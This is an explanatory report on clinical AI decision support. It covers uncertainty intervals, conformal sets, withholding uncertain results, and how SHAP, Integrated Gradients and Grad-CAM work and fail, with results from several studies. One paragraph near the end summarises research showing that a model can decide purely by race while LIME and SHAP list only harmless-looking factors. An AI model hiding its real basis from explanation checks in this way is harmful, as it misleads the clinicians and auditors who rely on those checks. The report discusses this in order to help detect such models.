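Even hospital staff can find ranges difficult to interpret. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a scheduling tool with nurses and shift planners. It forecast patients' care needs and staff absences, with a 95% interval around each forecast. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals, and the intervals made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from misreading the chart. The Danish psychologists could read the violin plots in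 their prototype correctly, so developers need to test each format with its intended users.

Conformal prediction presents uncertainty as a list of possible answers, such as pneumonia and heart failure for a breathless patient. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists in a preregistered experiment. It compared them with another kind of list that contained the right answer equally often, so that any difference would come from how conformal prediction adapts its lists to each case. The conformal lists improved people's decisions, though the tasks were not clinical.

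It is less clear how a clinician should use such a list. With calibrated probabilities of 55% for pneumonia and 30% for heart failure, she can weigh each diagnosis against the harm of missing it. A list of the two diagnoses doesn't show which is more likely. Even clinicians who fully understand the list could use it differently. One might consider only those two diagnoses, another might take the length of the list as a sign of how hard the case is, and another might choose a diagnosis outside the list because she has information the model lacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use these lists is underdefined for this reason.

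A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will test whether clinicians diagnose more accurately when an AI's probability comes with a 95% interval. About 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each assess eight invented patients with chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses from each patient's history, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI result. Half of the AI results will be deliberately misleading. All participants will see the AI's probability, so the trial will not test whether showing a certainty figure is better than showing none.

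The trial will also test a possible way to help clinicians combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study found difficult. In half of the cases, the software will combine the two for the clinician. For example, if she starts with an estimate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by six, the screen will show 60% (odds of 6 to 4). This works only if the AI's evidence does not repeat what she already took from the history. Otherwise, the software will count the same finding twice. As of late May 2026, UCSF listed the trial as not yet accepting participants.

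## Is it better to withhold an uncertain result than to label it?

A clinician who sees a doubtful result next to a low certainty figure can still follow it when it is wrong. Developers can hide such results instead, which is known as selective prediction. It works in four steps:

1. The software computes a result and a reliability score for it, such as the model's own probability or the spread of answers from an ensemble.
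2. It compares the score with a threshold that the developer chose in advance.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the clinician sees the result as usual.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the software hides the result and displays a message that the model defers to the clinician.

A message that the result was withheld matters because on many screens a blank already means low risk. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a tool displays only warnings. It warns about 220 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. It rates 600 as unlikely to have it, but 40 of them do. It withholds a result for the other 180 because it is too uncertain, and 60 of them have it. Without a message, the screen is blank for 780 patients, 13% of whom have pneumonia. With a message, the clinician knows that her patient is one of the 180, whose risk is 33%. That is close to the average for all patients,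 so she should rely on her own judgment and not read the message as an all-clear.

A stricter threshold makes the displayed results more accurate but leaves fewer of them. With the hypothetical tool from earlier, hiding the 20 results with 70% certainty raises the accuracy of the displayed results from 90% to 95%, but it removes 14 right answers along with six wrong ones. To do better than the tool on those 20 cases, the clinician has to get more than 14 right on her own, and the message that a result was withheld could affect how well she does.

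Researchers who simulate the benefits of hiding uncertain results usually assume that telling clinicians the AI has abstained doesn't affect their decisions. For the hidden cases, they use the decisions that clinicians made without AI.

### Simulated benefits

An early example is *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which simulated a screening system on past exams from the German national programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The AI gave every exam a score from 0 to 1. The system reported exams that scored below a lower cut-off as normal and flagged those above an upper cut-off as suspicious. A radiologist read the exams in between without seeing an AI result.

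The table shows how the simulation performed at two screening sites that supplied no training data. The upper cut-off is the same in every row, while the lower one becomes stricter.

| Cancers the lower cut-off was set to let through | Exams correctly cleared by AI | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
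| 3% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 2% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 1% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

As the AI clears fewer exams, the combined system finds more cancers, but it saves less work and raises more false alarms. When the AI had to decide every case, it found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, making it less accurate than a radiologist. The combination did better because the AI was very accurate on the exams it was confident about.

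To calculate these gains, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, including the wrong ones, and read the remaining exams exactly as before. They did this to avoid guessing how people would react. In practice, a radiologist who opens an exam without a prefilled normal report would know that the AI was not confident the exam was normal, which could make her more suspicious. The data also contained only cancers that screening had detected, so the simulation could not count any that both readers missed. The AI company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

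AI has since entered routine screening, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Routine use combines deferring uncertain exams with flagging suspicious ones, so its results alone don't show the separate effect of each.

In a newer simulation, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding results helps in emergency departments and whether it treats groups of patients fairly (*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*). They used records from Vanderbilt in Nashville and from a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage who would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. A separate program, the auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be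 wrong or highly uncertain, and the software hid those.

The clinicians were also simulated. They started from the decision in the patient's record and changed it only if the AI predicted something worse. In that case, they always changed it for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, so higher is better.

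| | Clinician alone | AI alone | All results shown | Best version with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Showing every result worked best where the AI was better than the clinicians. Where it was worse, hiding uncertain results prevented most of the harm, but clinicians did better with this approach than without AI only at Vanderbilt. Hiding results therefore helped most when a hospital might have done almost as well without the model.

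Withholding results could be unfair if an auditor learns that a model performs poorly for a certain group and hides most of that group's results. Other patients would then benefit from the AI while that group would not. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues compared patients by race, age and gender. For each pair of groups, they averaged the gap in the share of bad outcomes caught and the gap in the false alarm rate. For example, if the system catches 80% of bad outcomes in one group and 70% in the other, with false alarm rates of 10% and 14%, the gaps are 10 and 4 percentage points, and their average is 7.

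The worry did not come true in these data. With the realistic models, hiding results was often fairer than showing them all. But when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, hiding results never made decisions fairer than those the clinicians made alone. The researchers did not test a deliberately biased model, and their simulated clinicians could not react to a missing alert. They warn that real users might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or learn that the displayed predictions are usually right and stop checking them.

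### A test with real clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues used vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure to test how clinicians respond when an AI model defers by withholding a prediction. Of the 259 participants, 191 were physicians and 66 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause and chose treatments. Each participant completed three cases without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see a version that withheld some.

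The model scored each of the three diseases separately, so the second version could withhold its pneumonia score and still show scores for heart failure and COPD. This version hid 28 predictions, nearly all of which were wrong. The table covers only the diagnoses to which those predictions applied.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
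| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI and eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatment. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did when they saw the wrong predictions.

The 35% rise in missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues report is relative. The rate rose from 31% to 42%, so clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments. The 18% rise they report in missed diagnoses is presumably also relative.

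The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for diagnostic accuracy runs from 56% to 75% without AI and from 54% to 73% with the wrong predictions hidden, so the study does not show that the two are equal. The intervals for missed treatments also overlap (22% to 42% and 31% to 53%), although the difference was statistically significant. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of that difference.

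The choice of which predictions to hide was also unrealistically accurate. The researchers already knew the diagnoses and picked out the model's errors themselves, to separate the effect of deferring from the quality of the reliability score. A real score would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical models that work with images and text, cites recent evidence that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

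Even so, selective prediction did well across all the diagnoses. On the 107 predictions that were mostly right and always displayed, correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the group with deferrals. Hiding some predictions evidently did not lead people to ignore the rest. Across both sets, weighted by size, roughly 73% of treatment decisions were correct without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with the errors hidden. But clinicians missed more treatments in the cases deferred to them.

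### Why a deferral may look like a "no"

Participants in the group with deferrals had to correctly answer a question about what a deferral meant before continuing. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the disease, and that they should judge for themselves. Even so, Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent.

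They also suggest, as a second explanation, that when the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may stop looking once she has found one cause. In an earlier study of a conservation task, where participants saw either the AI's whole output or nothing, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Hiding the whole result might avoid the problem of a partial list, but for the 23 patients with a bad prediction, it would also have removed 41 predictions that were mostly right.

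Experience with clinical decision support tools may reduce the missed treatments associated with deferrals. Among the 181 participants who had never used such a tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferrals than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced participants were also older and more often physicians, so their experience may not be the reason. Having clinicians practise on deferred cases seems worth trying, since one question at the start was not enough.

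### Which errors does each approach produce?

A labeled result stays on the screen, so a clinician can still follow it when it is wrong. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty still followed some wrong advice, and they rejected slightly more correct advice than the other pharmacists did. Withholding an uncertain result prevents clinicians from being misled by it, but they may then miss a disease it could have helped them detect.

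Withholding and labeling both depend on the same reliability score. If a wrong result gets a high score, the software will neither withhold it nor label it uncertain. The choice therefore matters only for results that the score correctly identifies as weak, and some of those are still useful. A result with a calibrated 70% chance of being correct is worth showing to a clinician who would be right only 60% of the time on her own. Withholding makes more sense when the score has no sound basis, for example because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data.

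The choice also depends on which kind of error does more harm. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, hiding results reduced unnecessary treatment but increased missed treatment. The missed treatments are a strong reason for caution about hiding results on a ward where the main danger is failing to notice that a patient is getting worse. Hiding looks better where the main danger is unnecessary treatment.

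Software can also choose between the options case by case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system for medical images that sends each case to the AI alone, to a clinician working unaided, or to a clinician who sees the AI's advice. It learns from past cases which of the three tends to do best. Software can also hold back a warning until the clinician has formed an opinion. In the design by Leibig and colleagues, it would warn about a suspicious mammogram only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal.

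No experiment described here directly compared hiding a result with labelling it. Jabbour and colleagues' participants saw either a deferral or an ordinary score, with no warning that it was unreliable. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues propose a clinical trial with three groups: AI results for all patients, AI results with some hidden, and no AI. To compare hiding with labelling, the trial would need a fourth group, in which clinicians see the doubtful results with a warning.

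## How are the most heavily weighted factors worked out?

The best-known method for producing a factor list is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among members who contributed different amounts. In a clinical model, the members are the inputs, and SHAP divides among them the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average for a reference group.

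### Dividing a risk between two inputs

Suppose a model predicts deterioration from blood lactate and breathing rate. The reference group is all adults on the hospital's wards, and their average risk is 10%. To see what one input does by itself, the software gives the model the patient's own value for that input and takes the other from the reference group. The patient's lactate alone gives a risk of 20%, and her breathing rate alone gives 16%. Both together give 40%, which is the model's prediction for her.

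The rise of 30 points therefore has to be split between the two inputs. How much each input adds depends on which is included first, so its Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders.

| Order | Added by lactate | Added by breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Breathing rate first | 24 points (16% to 40%) | 6 points (10% to 16%) |
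| Average | 17 points | 13 points |

For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the patient's values for the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when i is added to S. For lactate, S is either empty or contains breathing rate, and each case has a weight of ½, so the score is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 16) = 17.

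Lundberg and Lee argue that this rule is the only additive scoring method that meets three conditions. First, the scores and the reference risk must add up to the prediction. Second, an absent input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall.

These conditions don't determine which reference group to use. Suppose the hospital compares the same patient with people already under close observation, whose average risk is 25%. Her lactate alone now gives 30%, her breathing rate alone gives 35%, and the two together still give 40%. In either order, lactate adds 5 points and breathing rate adds 10, so breathing rate now ranks first. Lactate adds less with this group because many patients under observation also have high lactate.

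Both lists correctly explain why her risk is higher, but one compares her with ward patients in general and the other with patients who are already causing concern. A nurse cannot tell which comparison a list uses unless the screen names the reference group.

### Models with many inputs

An exact calculation for 55 inputs would involve 2⁵⁵ sets, or about 36 quadrillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. Tools use approximations instead. One uses a random sample of the possible orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on many mixtures of the patient's values and reference values, then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the scores.

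Other versions use the model's structure. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees and Deep SHAP for neural networks, but still describes the approach as very time-consuming.

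To save time, many of these tools treat the inputs as unrelated when they fill in missing values. This can create impossible patients. For example, a tool might combine one patient's systolic blood pressure of 80 with another's diastolic pressure of 95, even though systolic pressure is always higher. The model was not trained on such patients, but its output for them still affects the scores.

### Integrated Gradients

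Brown and colleagues made their factor lists with another method, Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading. Suppose the predicted risk rises with lactate up to a value of 4 and then stays level. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slight change in lactate doesn't alter the predicted risk, so the gradient is zero even if lactate accounts for all of the rise in her predicted risk.

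Integrated Gradients therefore begins at a baseline and moves all the inputs in small steps along a straight line to the patient's values. It computes the gradients at each step and averages them:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for input i between b and x

The patient's values are x and the baseline values are b. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for x and b. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases as their baseline. Clinicians saw the scores rescaled to standard deviations rather than expressed as points of risk.

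Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same rise in a model's output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case being explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the case. The first input is always the smaller one along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley value instead averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the input that changes last gets the credit, and each ends up with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

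### How software draws a heat map

Many heat maps on medical images come from a method called Grad-CAM, after the paper that introduced it, *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid records where in the image a certain pattern appeared. To make a map for pneumonia, the software takes four steps:

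1. It runs the X-ray through the network and takes the score for pneumonia.
2. It works out how much that score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average over the grid becomes the grid's weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Developers can do this without changing or retraining the network, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* points out. But the map is blurred. If the grids have 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers about 2% of the X-ray, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

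### Overlapping inputs and short lists

Hospital records often contain the same information more than once. Suppose a patient's pulse appears in both the monitor data and the nurses' chart, the two always match, and a fast pulse adds 12 points of risk. One model uses only the monitor reading, and another splits the weight equally between the two readings. Both models make the same prediction for every patient. But if the software that works out the factors treats the inputs as unrelated, it assigns 12 points to the monitor reading in the first model and 6 points to each reading in the second.

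Lundberg and Lee's original definition gives a different result in this case because it accounts for what one input reveals about another. Under it, even the first model's scores are 6 and 6, so the list includes a chart reading that the model never uses. The chart reading gets all 12 points if it enters first, because it already reveals the pulse, and none if it enters second.

The split also affects the ranking. An input worth 9 points would rank above both pulse readings, although the two together count for more. Something similar could happen on the ward, because Brown and colleagues' method scored every reading at every time separately. The credit for a breathing rate that has been high all day may be spread over many readings, while all the credit for a single lactate test goes to one result.

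One remedy is to score related inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed in those cases. On a ward, the display could show one entry for "breathing" that covers the breathing rate and the oxygen setting over several hours. Someone would still have to decide which inputs belong together.

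Clinicians tend to prefer short lists, but these leave out lower-ranked factors that offset each other. Suppose a patient's risk is 20 points above the reference and the five factors on the screen add up to 14. The other 50 inputs then account for 6 points. Each may contribute almost nothing, or some may add 18 points in total while others, such as the patient's age and normal kidney function, take away 12. The nurse would see the same screen in both cases. She could tell them apart if the screen also showed how many points the unlisted factors add in total and how many they take away.

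### Association and cause

A factor can have a high score without causing patients to deteriorate, as with the negative cocaine test in the readmission model. The oxygen setting is another example, because nurses give more oxygen to patients who are already ill. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past patients, and oxygen helps those who get it.

| | On extra oxygen | Not on extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|
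| Pneumonia | 45 of 150 deteriorated (30%) | 20 of 50 deteriorated (40%) |
| No pneumonia | 1 of 50 deteriorated (2%) | 30 of 750 deteriorated (4%) |
| All patients | 46 of 200 deteriorated (23%) | 50 of 800 deteriorated (6%) |

Patients on oxygen did better whether or not they had pneumonia. But a model with no input for pneumonia learns from the bottom row, which combines the two groups, that patients on oxygen are at much higher risk, so oxygen gets a large positive score. The prediction is useful and the score accurately reflects the model, but turning the oxygen down would harm the patient while lowering the displayed risk.

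A better attribution method would only describe more precisely what the model has learned, so it would not solve this problem. The scores also don't show whether the prediction is right, because they add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference risk whether it is right or wrong. Heat maps have the same limitation. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, shows Grad-CAM maps for ten X-rays that the model classified as abnormal, five correctly and five wrongly. A second method, XRAI, generally highlighted regions similar to those in the Grad-CAM maps for both groups, so agreement between the two methods did not distinguish the false alarms from the correct results.

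### Does the display reflect the model?

Researchers have tested in several ways whether the scores and maps accurately describe the model, starting with heat maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In another test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise the wrong answers. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, because their maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same when the network's numbers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image without using the network.

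Randomising the model's top layers scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the answer, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map. A person could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. The same could happen with an X-ray, where almost any map that follows the edges of the ribs and heart will look anatomical.

Some researchers think the tests were too harsh. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), other researchers later argued that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed when they combined several objects in one picture, with the relevant object in a known place. This is a reason not to reject a method over one failed test, but a pass isn't very informative either, because a map can change with the network and still highlight the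 wrong area.

### Methods that disagree

Two methods may list different factors for the same prediction, even if both describe the model well. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict.

The researchers then compared six methods by how many top factors they shared, whether they ranked them in the same order, and whether they agreed on which factors raised or lowered the output. The methods included Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The methods also generally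 disagreed more on loan data with 20 inputs than on criminal justice data with seven. None of the data were clinical, but this pattern raises concern about a ward model with 55 inputs.

Other pairs of methods agreed well. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. But when the researchers ranked individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and a method called SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is practically zero.

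The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a gradient shows what a slight change would do, whereas SHAP compares the patient with a reference group. The practical problem is choosing between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that they did not know how to decide. A nurse has even less to go on because she sees only the list that the developer chose.

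*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more often when explaining them. The list of main factors would then depend less on which method the developer chose. The methods could still agree on a misleading list, for example if they all divided the credit for a duplicated pulse reading in the same way.

A developer may also want to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a developer can build a model that decides purely by race while both methods list only harmless-looking factors. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models. Hospitals can check more directly by comparing the model's results and errors across groups of patients instead of relying on the supplier's factor lists.

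### Limits that no better software can remove

A positive score for lactate does not imply that a higher lactate would raise the predicted risk, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. This is true even when lactate is the model's only input. Suppose the reference risk is 10% and the patient's lactate brings it to 30%. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give lactate 20 points, because the scores have to add up to the difference. They give the same 20 points whether the model's predicted risk is still rising at the patient's lactate value or peaked at a lower value and is already falling.

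Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any patient and any input if the model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. If someone uses the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, their success rates on models where it would and on models where it wouldn't cannot be guaranteed to total more than 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem covers every method that treats inputs separately when the model does and whose scores add up to the difference from the reference.

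This is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether someone could tell from the scores if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

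The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the scores are reliable. This supports Rudin's case for readable models. The theorem also concerns what would happen if an input changed, and a factor list can be useful even if it doesn't show this, for example by prompting the nurse to check the oxygen setting.

Users can run the model again with a corrected reading to see what the risk would be, as Babic and colleagues suggest. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this kind of direct testing, though a general guarantee requires many runs. In their example, a test of whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten pixels under a watermark needed roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of cases.

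### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Heat maps on medical images can also be compared with radiologists' markings of where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well radiologists agree with each other. The comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

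The researchers measured overlap, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. They also counted a hit whenever the map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but averaged 27% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hits. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% worse. Small, scattered or irregular findings were the hardest, as expected from a coarse grid. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the second group on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56% better.

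A network can also be accurate while its heat map is poor. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

When a map disagrees with the radiologists' markings, it is hard to know whether the model or the map is at fault, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. The radiologists marked where the finding was, but the map is supposed to show what the model used. If a model recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, an accurate map will highlight the drain and score badly, while a map that highlights the collapsed part of the lung will score well but hide the model's reliance on the drain.

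Asking clinicians whether maps look sensible has the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray model. They judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area and that 9% highlighted irrelevant marks or artefacts. All the maps came from correct classifications, so in that 9% the network may have reached the right answer through a shortcut, like the word "portable" in Rudin's example. For the rest, the review showed only that clinicians found the maps plausible. To test whether the maps were faithful, the researchers would have had to cover or alter the highlighted areas and check whether the network's answer changed. Even then, the answer might change only because the training images contained no blacked-out patches.

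## Does listing the main factors behind a risk score improve decisions?

A factor list can help a clinician catch a wrong risk score if it shows her something she knows to be untrue or incomplete. Suppose a nurse's colleague typed a patient's breathing rate as 81 instead of 18, and the predicted risk rose to 40%. If the list starts with "breathing rate 81", the nurse will probably notice the mistake at once, because she can see the patient is breathing normally. Without the number, "breathing rate" looks like a good reason for concern.

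A list can also help clinicians notice that a model is missing a relevant fact. A patient who is bleeding usually has a fast pulse, but beta-blockers slow the heart and can hide this sign. A model with no input for medicines may give a bleeding patient on beta-blockers a low risk score, mainly because of a pulse of 78. A nurse who knows about the beta-blocker and sees that the pulse lowered the score has good reason to doubt it. She can see this only if the list includes factors that lower the risk as well as those that raise it.

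Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe how explanations are supposed to protect people from bad advice. The clinician reads the explanation that comes with the advice, notices that it is faulty or doesn't justify the advice, and rejects the advice. This fails if she doesn't read the explanation, or if the explanation looks fine even though the advice is wrong.

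Familiar factors are likely to seem plausible even when an alert is false. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts are true, and a nurse finds the factor list plausible for 27 of the 30 true alerts and 60 of the 70 false ones. Of the 87 alerts with a plausible list, 27 (31%) are true, compared with 30% of all alerts. If she becomes much more confident in an alert because its list is plausible, she is overconfident.

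### How far the advice moves people

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested factor lists with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each vignette, they made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The advice came in three versions: the result only, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical terms. Each version came with six vignettes, and the order of the versions varied.

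The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the AI recommends 6, and she orders 5. She moved 3 of the 4 units between her plan and the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had followed it completely.

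The formula doesn't include the right answer, so the weight is 0.75 whether the patient needed 6 units or 2. The advice improved the surgeon's order if the patient needed 6, but led her to order 3 units too many if the patient needed 2.

The table shows the average weights by seniority and department. (The group sizes are calculated from the published averages.)

| | Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
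|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Across all 63 clinicians, the averages work out to roughly 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Faculty members were the least willing to follow a bare result, but with the fullest display they moved as far as the residents did. The size of that change is very uncertain because there were only 11 faculty members.

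The surgeons' results are especially relevant because the decisions were about surgical patients. Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). But their average usability score for the system clearly improved, from 58 to 69 out of 100, as did their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations. A hospital that only surveyed these surgeons would have concluded that the explanations worked, even though there was no clear evidence that they had changed what the surgeons ordered.

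The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the final orders were better for patients. It is therefore evidence that explanations persuade clinicians, not that they improve decisions.

It is also unclear why the clinical explanation was persuasive. It added words to a display of scores, and some people may find words easier to use. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another way of scoring inputs, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 shown as text over SHAP shown as a chart. They concluded that format often matters more than content.

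Clinicians also give substantial weight to algorithms' advice in other settings. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, then received advice. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician.

### Factor lists that made no difference to acceptance

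Two earlier experiments found that clinicians did not follow advice more closely when it came with a factor list. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, recruited 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna. Each doctor read the records of 59 real patients on ordinary wards and estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care. The doctors then saw a computed survival figure, with or without a chart of influential factors, and estimated again.

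The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases, the doctors did not change their estimate. In the rest, they typically moved it halfway to the advice.

The chart contained no real information about how the computer had reached its figure. It mixed real and invented factors, and the researchers had generated all its values at random. Some doctors questioned the factors, which may be why the chart did not increase acceptance. But at least seven months later, the researchers asked the doctors to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. Both systems had given the same figures, so the higher trust had no basis in the quality of the advice.

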